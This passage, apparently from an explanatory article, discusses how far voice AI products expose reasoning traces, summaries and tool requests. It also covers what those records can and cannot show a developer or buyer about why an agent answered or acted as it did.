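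Similarly, a product may show the model's whole reasoning trace, a summary of it, or nothing. Even a full trace supports the editing tests only if the developer can put an altered version back into the model. A summary is a separate text, so it can't have affected the answer unless the model received it before answering, as in the system of Ao and colleagues. Google offers Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking for complex requests, but a buyer can't infer from the name whether users will see a full trace, a summary, or nothing. Buyers can check the developer documentation for the exact model and version, though both OpenAI and Google can change this with a new release.

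Voice agents leave one kind of text that is easier to interpret, the written requests they send to outside tools. In a demonstration on Mistral's *Voxtral 3* page, a caller begins a reference number with "4402", then corrects herself to "4420 1187". The agent then requests a referral letter with the number 4420 1187. The software that finds the letter receives only that request, so the number in it determines which letter comes back, whatever the captions contain. Schaeff lists similar requests among the abilities of Gemini 3.8 Live. For this one step, the log is as traceable as a cascade's transcript. If an agent books the wrong appointment, a developer can compare the request with the recording to learn whether the agent sent the wrong number, but not whether it misheard the caller or missed her correction.
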